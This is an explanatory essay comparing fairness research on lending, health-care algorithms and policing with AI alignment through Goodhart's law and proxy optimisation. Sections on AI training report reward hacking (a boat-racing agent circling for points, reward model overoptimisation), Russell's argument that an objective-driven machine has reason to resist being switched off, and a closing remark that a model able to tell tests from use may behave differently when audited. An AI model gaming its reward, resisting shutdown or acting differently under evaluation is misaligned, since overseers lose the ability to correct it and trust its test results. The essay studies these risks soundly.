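In the first three rows, the proxy improves steadily while the goal improves and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures this effect as the drop in true reward from its peak to its value under full optimisation pressure. Here the drop is 15 points.

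Varying the quota in Coate and Loury's hiring example shows the same pattern. A quota of 59% instead of 65% would make employers promote the workers with unclear test results but nobody who had failed. If training then adjusts round by round, 56% of the group will train, and employers will choose to promote 65% without further pressure. The weaker quota therefore leads to equality between the groups, while a 65% quota imposed from the start leads to the patronising equilibrium.

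### Equal selection rates that help or hurt

The last row of the lending table is the best evidence against calling these failures cases of Goodhart's law. The gap is zero, as it is under the heavy fine, yet group A's average rises instead of falling. Since both policies do equally well on the proxy, their performance on it can't explain the difference in outcomes. The outcomes differ because the bank, when left to choose among equal rates, took the most profitable one.

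Economists would recognise this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the problem of specifying an AI system's reward as closely related. On this reading, the incomplete objective is the bank's profit, which leaves out what happens to borrowers. Without a fairness rule, the bank's caution about defaults protected borrowers as a side effect. Parity removed that protection by requiring the bank to make additional loans in group A if it wanted to make profitable loans in group B.

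A proxy that someone maximises works differently from one that acts as a constraint. Training a neural network means adjusting it to lower a loss function, so, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out, the measure is the target by definition. A machine that maximises a proxy keeps raising it as far as it can, but a bank under a parity constraint has no reason to do more for parity once the rates are equal. The bank looks for the cheapest way to comply, so the danger is in whatever the constraint still allows.

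Manheim and Garrabrant would not exclude constraints for this reason. Their basic model is itself a constraint, since a regulator rules out every state of the world where the proxy is below some threshold. But their model of regressional and extremal effects has only one actor. In lending, a second actor chooses among the policies that remain, so the case is partly adversarial even though its curve looks extremal.

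There was also probably never a regularity to break down. The central banks that Goodhart described had watched money and national income move together for years, but nobody had comparable evidence that equal approval rates went with rising credit scores. People who adopted parity to raise scores assumed that more loans would help, but for applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, this was false before any fairness rule existed. One could therefore attribute the failure to a wrong causal model rather than to Goodhart's law. However, Manheim and Garrabrant list mistaken beliefs about causes among the sources of Goodhart effects, so the objection fails on their broad definition.

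Goodhart's law does not apply if the people who adopted parity never meant it to raise anyone's score. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) suggests treating fairness criteria not as specifications of fairness but as conditions that it may be unreasonable to violate, each of which guards against a particular harm. A criterion adopted for that purpose is not a proxy for welfare, so a fall in welfare is a drawback of using it rather than a Goodhart effect.

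For someone who did adopt parity to help group A, the label "Goodhart's law" seems right but incomplete. The heavy fine pushed the bank to lend past the point where lending helped group A, and the bank did this instead of cutting its loans to group B because it served the bank's interests. The label misleads if it suggests that weaker enforcement is the only cure, because a rate set by the regulator helps group A just as much.

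### A proxy in the training label

A proxy can also enter a system through the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The best-documented case is from American health care, where hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Many hospitals use commercial software to choose these patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used tool that predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

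Obermeyer and colleagues had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large hospital. The tool was fair as a predictor of costs, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and poorer relations with doctors. An accurate prediction of costs would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

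Of the patients whom the hospital selected automatically, 17.7% were Black. Selecting equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised this to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
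|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are plausible, and each model predicts the other outcomes reasonably well, but the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The tool's manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own records of 3.7 million patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the number of excess conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, fell by 84%.

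A fairness criterion would not have repaired this tool. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the hospital's records but 17.7% of the patients selected for the programme, so the tool was already selecting them at a higher rate than white patients. Demographic parity would have reduced their share of the programme to about 12%, when their needs called for much more. The effect of equal opportunity would have depended on how the hospital defined the patients who ought to be selected. If it had defined them by high costs, the criterion would have had the same flaw as the label, because it would have left out sick patients whose care had cost little.

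Of the four kinds of Goodhart effect, this case is closest to the regressional kind. Costs depend on access to care as well as illness, so selecting the most expensive patients partly means selecting those with the best access. Manheim and Garrabrant say that ignoring an additional cause like this can make a regressional effect worse. But the difference in illness also existed outside the extreme scores that the hospital acted on, and correcting for it would have raised the share of Black patients at every cut-off above the median. This looks much more like a proxy that was wrong from the start than a regressional effect, because cost was a poor measure of Black patients' needs before anyone built a model to predict it.

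The hospital already had records of patients' illnesses, so researchers could check the label without changing any decisions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the least biased of the same three labels from only 1,024 patients. No similar check can show how parity affects borrowers, because the harm comes from loans the bank has not yet made.

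### What to observe

A regulator trying to tell a Goodhart effect from a criterion that was wrong from the start would have to track the protected group's outcomes as enforcement increases from zero. If a slight reduction in the gap helps the group and a larger one hurts it, the criterion was locally valid, in Neth's sense, and then failed when enforced more strictly. Lending under demographic parity follows this pattern in the worked example. If even the smallest reduction hurts the group, the criterion was never a useful proxy for the group's welfare. Ben-Porat and colleagues' bank complied with equal opportunity by turning away reliable borrowers in group A, so the group was worse off from the first loan withdrawn.

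Results from a single level of enforcement cannot show whether a failure is a case of Goodhart's law. Someone who saw only the results of enforcing exact parity might conclude that parity was useless, when a milder version would have helped.

The answer also depends on how the bank lends to begin with. A lender that earns as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default already makes some loans that lower borrowers' scores on average. Lending more to group A to move towards parity would then hurt the group immediately, although it would help at a more cautious bank. A criterion can therefore be wrong from the start for one lender and not for another.

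To find out how much the bank's interests matter, the regulator would need to compare policies that meet the criterion equally well, such as a common rate of 35% and a common rate of 60%. If these policies affect the group very differently, deciding who chooses between them matters more than adjusting how strict the rule is.

Real outcomes also change for unrelated reasons, and Neth notes that the effects of optimising a proxy may be delayed. If a bank tightened its rule just before a recession, borrowers' scores would fall whether or not the rule was harmful. The regulator would need to compare several similar branches with different, randomly assigned limits on the gap, including at least one that kept the old policy, and follow their applicants long enough to see defaults.

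## Whether the findings carry over to AI alignment

AI developers can run such an experiment more easily than a bank can, because they don't have to lend anyone money. They can keep training a model on the same proxy and check at each stage whether its behaviour is still improving. In some studies of this kind, performance on the real goal rose and then fell, as group A's average credit score did under heavier fines. Some researchers treat fairness and alignment as one problem, while others think a lending rule and an AI agent have too little in common for studying one to reveal much about the other. Researchers in the two fields may also have shared methods without learning much from each other's findings.

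### Fairness as one value among several

Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, treat algorithmic bias as part of the wider problem of building systems that achieve their objectives while respecting society's values. These values include privacy and safety as well as fairness, and they can conflict. For example, a model may need more data on a minority group to work well for that group, but collecting the data puts the group's privacy at greater risk.

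Osoba and colleagues mainly argue that a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes a month, and each police patrol discovers two crimes a month wherever it works. With six patrols in the first neighbourhood and four in the second, the police record 12 crimes in the first and 8 in the second. Software that sends patrols to wherever recorded crime is highest may look fair, since it ignores race and counts every recorded crime equally. But if it moves one patrol a month, all ten will be in the first neighbourhood after four months, and the police will discover no crimes in the second. Osoba and colleagues cite simulations in which predictive policing produced this kind of runaway feedback.

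Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, call such failures "social value misalignment". Their examples include facial analysis software that works less well for women and non-white people. They see AI as continuous with earlier technologies, which also raised concerns about injustice and safety, but they think its intelligence and autonomy create new problems. A system that learns and chooses its own actions can find solutions, or ways of failing, that surprise its designers.

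Both papers classify unfairness as misalignment because an unfair system violates a value that people hold. This is nearly true by definition, and it does not show that unfair systems and misaligned agents fail for the same reason.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, do propose a common reason, which is that every metric is only a proxy for what people care about. One of their examples is a model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records. Its best predictors included accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which do not cause strokes. The records showed only who had been diagnosed with a stroke, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

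They also describe English hospitals that had to meet a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen in that time. Thomas and Uminsky think AI makes such problems worse because it is efficient at optimising metrics. They count reward hacking, in which a learning algorithm finds an unintended way to score well, among these problems. But in most of their cases, people game the metric, either alone or together with software.

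### Learning values from human judgement

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI systems learn from people's judgements about everyday situations instead of relying on simple statistical fairness constraints. It observes that researchers tried such constraints first, then found that they conflict with each other and are inappropriate in many situations. It also objects that the constraints reduce complex ideas about law and justice to simple mathematics.

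Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples, of which about 27,000 concern justice. To test impartiality, they asked workers to describe how one person usually treats another, then to write reasonable and unreasonable explanations for a change in that treatment. A language model had to tell which explanations were reasonable, and it got credit only if it classified every explanation in a related set correctly. The best model did this for 60% of the justice sets in the ordinary test and 38% in a harder one.

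This approach handles context better than a rule such as equal selection rates, but it does not remove the conflict between criteria. Many people would find both sides' standards in the COMPAS dispute reasonable, but an imperfect tool could not have met both for the defendants involved, whether its designer wrote the standards as equations or learned them from a survey.

A learned model of human values is also a proxy. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to score how pleasant a situation is. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,000 at 14.9, so an agent that maximised this score would turn down the extra money. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than being in a severe car accident. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, but a stronger model's errors would matter too if an agent searched for situations the model overrated.

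Hendrycks and colleagues describe the dataset as large enough to measure what a model knows about ethics but too small to teach the model ethics. This resembles the distinction Weerts and colleagues draw between using a fairness criterion as a metric and enforcing it as a constraint. Hendrycks and colleagues still hope that a robust model of human values could eventually protect against reward hacking.

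Another problem raised in fairness research is that what a system learns from people depends on whose judgements the developer collects and whether those judgements are defensible. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people judged how self-driving cars should act in emergencies. People broadly agreed that saving more lives is better, but those in poorer countries also tended to give more weight to the lives of people with high status, which is hard to justify however many people do it.

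### What an AI agent can do that a lending rule cannot

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares how the fields approach their work. Sarah Dean earlier co-wrote the lending study with Liu. The table summarises the comparison.

| | AI safety | Fair machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers want | A system that learns what people value | Guarantees about who gets what |
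| How they use optimisation | Design incentives so that agents produce a chosen result | Adjust single decisions in a world the model treats as fixed |
| How they reach agreement | Forecasts by technical experts | Debate across disciplines, including the people affected |
| How they handle failure | Prove in advance that the system is beneficial, or switch it off | Let people contest decisions, then revise the system or refuse to use it |

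Dean and colleagues describe research cultures and do not argue that lessons cannot transfer. Liu and colleagues' model also fits the right-hand column poorly, since its purpose is to show how decisions change people's later situations. But the comparison helps explain why someone might doubt that we can learn much about an AI agent from a failure in lending.

One reason to doubt that the findings carry over is that a lending rule does not search for loopholes. Under demographic parity, the bank chooses one number, the common selection rate, and anyone can work out the results of each choice. An agent with four possible moves at each of 20 steps can follow about a trillion different sequences, and its designer can consider only a few of them. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles, crashing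 into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race.

This difference is large, but the two fields still overlap. Meta trained its advertising system by reinforcement learning, the same general method that produced the circling boat, though the loss of reach did not require an ingenious loophole. Where the software is simple, people can look for loopholes themselves, as the English hospitals did. An AI agent can find a loophole during training without anyone intending it or noticing, so holding someone responsible is less effective at preventing it.

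Another argument, only partly true, is that people can measure and reverse the harm a lending rule does. A bank can restore its old thresholds in a day, but that doesn't remove a default from a borrower's record. Measuring the harm would also require following borrowers for years. By contrast, researchers could see the boat going in circles and easily retrain it.

The case against carrying the findings over is stronger for AI systems that might resist correction. Gabriel and Ghazavi report Stuart Russell's argument that a machine with a definite objective has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot achieve the objective otherwise. A credit threshold has no objective of its own. A bank that profits from the threshold may resist changing it, but a regulator can fine the bank or order it to stop. We can therefore learn very little from the lending research about how to keep control of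 a capable agent.

People also disagree about what fairness criteria are for, which makes it harder to say whether one has failed. The boat race is unusually simple in this respect, because everyone agrees that the boat should have finished. According to Gabriel and Ghazavi, alignment researchers disagree about whether AI should follow a person's instructions, intentions or preferences. Any of these can be misinformed or unethical, and most technical work considers only one person giving orders to one system.

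Once a system affects many people, its designers face the same disputes as a lender does. Osoba and colleagues doubt that each application has a single correct value, or that everyone affected would agree on it if it did. Disputes over intent therefore distinguish fairness from toy alignment problems much more than they distinguish it from the design of a chatbot that millions of people use.

### Causal diagrams for bias and manipulation

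The clearest exchange between the fields is a method for working out what an optimised system has an incentive to do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents a system as a diagram with one node for its decision, one for its utility and others for facts about the world. Arrows show how the nodes affect each other and what the system can observe. A researcher can find possible incentives from the shape of the diagram without knowing the exact probabilities.

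Consider a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, and those opinions affect what they click on:

posts → opinions → clicks

The system may have an incentive to change people's opinions because there is a path from the decision through opinions to the reward. The 2019 paper applied the same kind of analysis to fairness, to determine when a system would use information about an applicant to infer a sensitive attribute such as race. It also studied question-answering systems, which might have an incentive to influence the world through their answers.

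*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) corrected a weakness in this method, which counted influences that an agent could not actually achieve. *Agent Incentives* (2021) then proved an exact link to counterfactual fairness, a criterion from the fairness literature. A decision is counterfactually fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, with everything that her group affects changing accordingly. The theorem covers systems that make one decision:

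every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair ⇔ the sensitive attribute has a response incentive

A response incentive exists when every optimal policy's decisions depend on an attribute, directly or through something the attribute affects. Suppose a bank breaks even on loans with an 80% chance of repayment and sees only where applicants live. Applicants in one area have a 90% chance of repaying, and those in another have a 70% chance. If race affects where people live, the best policy approves some applicants it would have refused if they had been of another race. Every optimal policy is therefore unfair in this sense, even though the bank never sees anyone's race. If the chances were 90% and 85%, the best policy would be to approve everyone, and the incentive would disappear.

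*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses related ideas to counter manipulation, by training an agent to ignore rewards that it gains through a part of the world it should not exploit. Suppose post A would get five clicks, while post B would get three and also change users' opinions in a way that leads to four more. An ordinary recommender chooses B, which gets seven clicks in total. A recommender whose objective leaves out clicks gained by changing opinions chooses A, because it counts only three clicks for B.

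Fairness researchers had already separated causal paths in a similar way. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, which Liu and colleagues cite, Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as the effect of a sensitive attribute along unacceptable paths. For example, an employer might accept an effect of sex on hiring through a strength test the job requires, but not a direct effect.

This is good evidence that methods moved between the two fields, though both also drew on older work. Influence diagrams date from the 1980s, and much of the theory of causal paths comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Counterfactual fairness is a more specific example of borrowing, because fairness researchers defined it before alignment researchers proved theorems about it. Seldonian algorithms are also useful in both fields, as the experiments with student grades and diabetes treatment showed.

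However, the method would not have predicted the main result about lending. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan affects the borrower's credit score, but the new score does not affect the bank's profit because there is only one round of lending. The bank therefore has no incentive to raise or lower anyone's score. The fall in group A's average score is a side effect, which a test for incentives to control the score would miss. If the bank lent to the same people again, their scores would affect its later profits, and it would have an incentive to influence those scores.

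### Who cited whom

If alignment researchers had learned about proxies from fairness research, one would expect their papers to cite it. Liu and colleagues' lending paper and Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects both appeared in March 2018, so neither is likely to have influenced the first version of the other. Liu and colleagues cite work on fairness criteria, credit and affirmative action, but nothing on Goodhart's law or AI safety. The February 2019 revision of Manheim and Garrabrant's paper lists seven sources, none of them about fairness.

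Alignment researchers already had the basic idea by then. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had described reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and OpenAI published the boat-racing example the same year. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the general concern to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In 1960 he warned that people who build a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

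Later papers make some connections between the two fields, mostly by bringing ideas about Goodhart's law into research on fairness and social harms. Thomas and Uminsky use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification in their paper on the social harms of metrics, and Weerts and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to fairness constraints in 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a lesson from fairness research, but it concerns conflicting and oversimplified criteria, and they cite neither Liu and colleagues nor Manheim and Garrabrant. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses four earlier works on Goodhart's law in AI, none of which is a study of fairness.

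The documents contain no evidence that alignment researchers learned about proxy optimisation from the lending results. The two fields more likely reached similar conclusions separately. A few reference lists cannot settle the question, though, because researchers also learn from colleagues and talks, and some people worked close to both fields. Dean's co-author Thomas Krendl Gilbert, for example, was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at Berkeley.

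*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) rates research areas by how much they could help prevent AI from causing human extinction. It gives fairness research 6 out of 10, compared with 7 for computational social choice (the study of how algorithms can combine many people's preferences) and 8 for accountability.

Critch valued fairness research mainly because it deals with society-wide values that are difficult to write down. The essay also argues that governments find it easier to demand something of companies, such as fairness, once researchers have made technical progress on it. It acknowledges that most fairness research was not done with extinction in mind, and it does not present the field as a source of evidence about optimising proxies.

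### Optimising a proxy during AI training

Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, so that it can predict which answers people will prefer. They then optimise a language model to get high scores from the reward model. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite two alignment studies of how this can go wrong.

In one, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed a goal they could measure exactly. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained other reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised answers against these proxies and tracked the score from the large model, which served as the true score. In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one the proxy rates highest. The true score roughly followed the formula

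true score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the answer that a proxy scores highest out of 60,000 is hardly better than picking the highest-scoring of four. This resembles the lending example, where a moderate fine helped group A and a heavy one hurt it. But Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data generally gave better results. Demographic parity can't be improved this way, because more data does not make the selection rate a better measure of how loans affect borrowers.

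Developers commonly limit over-optimisation by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The other study, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), shows that this can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one answer in a million gets a reward of a million by mistake. If the language model learns to give such answers 1% of the time, the amount they add to its average reward rises from 1 to 10,000. Yet by the usual measure, d² in the formula above, its behaviour changes by only about 0.08, compared with 4 for picking the best of 150 answers. The reward models the researchers tested did not seem to have errors of this kind, so the failure is a risk for other possible systems.

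Optimising a proxy commonly raises the true reward and then lowers it, but this is not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in many small simulated environments, and more optimisation eventually reduced the true reward in about a fifth of their experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The rule requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, and it may stop training too early if that limit is set cautiously. These are older experiments on simple systems, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about how often it affects current models.

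"Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) examined whether good behaviour in training carries over to other situations, using older Claude models. The researchers tested how the models behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases similar to the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although this training looked quite different from the test. Training on stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, also helped.

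The failure in the first experiment was less like the harm in lending than like the case of a company that picks the fairest-looking of 20 models on one set of data and finds that the advantage disappears on another. The audits did not show the model getting worse, so in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms the extra optimisation was useless rather than harmful.

### Which lessons hold in both fields

In both fields, a good score is weak evidence of a good result unless someone measures the result separately, but the check needed can differ. Different tests revealed that Kutasov and colleagues' test score did not predict behaviour elsewhere. In the lending example, the bank's approval rates were equal and would have been equal in any new sample of applicants, so only information about what happened to borrowers could have revealed the harm. An AI developer has the same problem as the bank if they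 test a model on new cases but keep scoring it with the same flawed reward model.

Optimising the proxy less strongly can also help in both fields when the proxy works at first. A regulator can use a smaller fine, and a developer can stop training earlier. Both need some information about the real goal to know how strongly to optimise.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving those whom the system affects. They cite a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, because several measures are harder to game than one. This is sensible advice for lenders and AI developers, but more metrics do not guarantee safety. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out, however many things it includes. Interviews with borrowers or users may reveal something that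 nobody thought to measure.

Other findings depend on the details of lending. Whether parity harmed group A depended on its share of the applicants, but training a language model on a single reward involves no trade-off between groups. The best remedy in the lending example was also unusually simple, since a regulator could set both approval rates at 35%. No single number would specify how an AI agent should behave when it writes software or answers questions on any subject.

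The comparison may be weakest for auditing. A credit threshold treats an applicant the same way whether or not an auditor is watching, so an audit of the rule can be accurate even if the bank is dishonest. An AI model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave differently when tested, and the lending studies do not show how to detect this.
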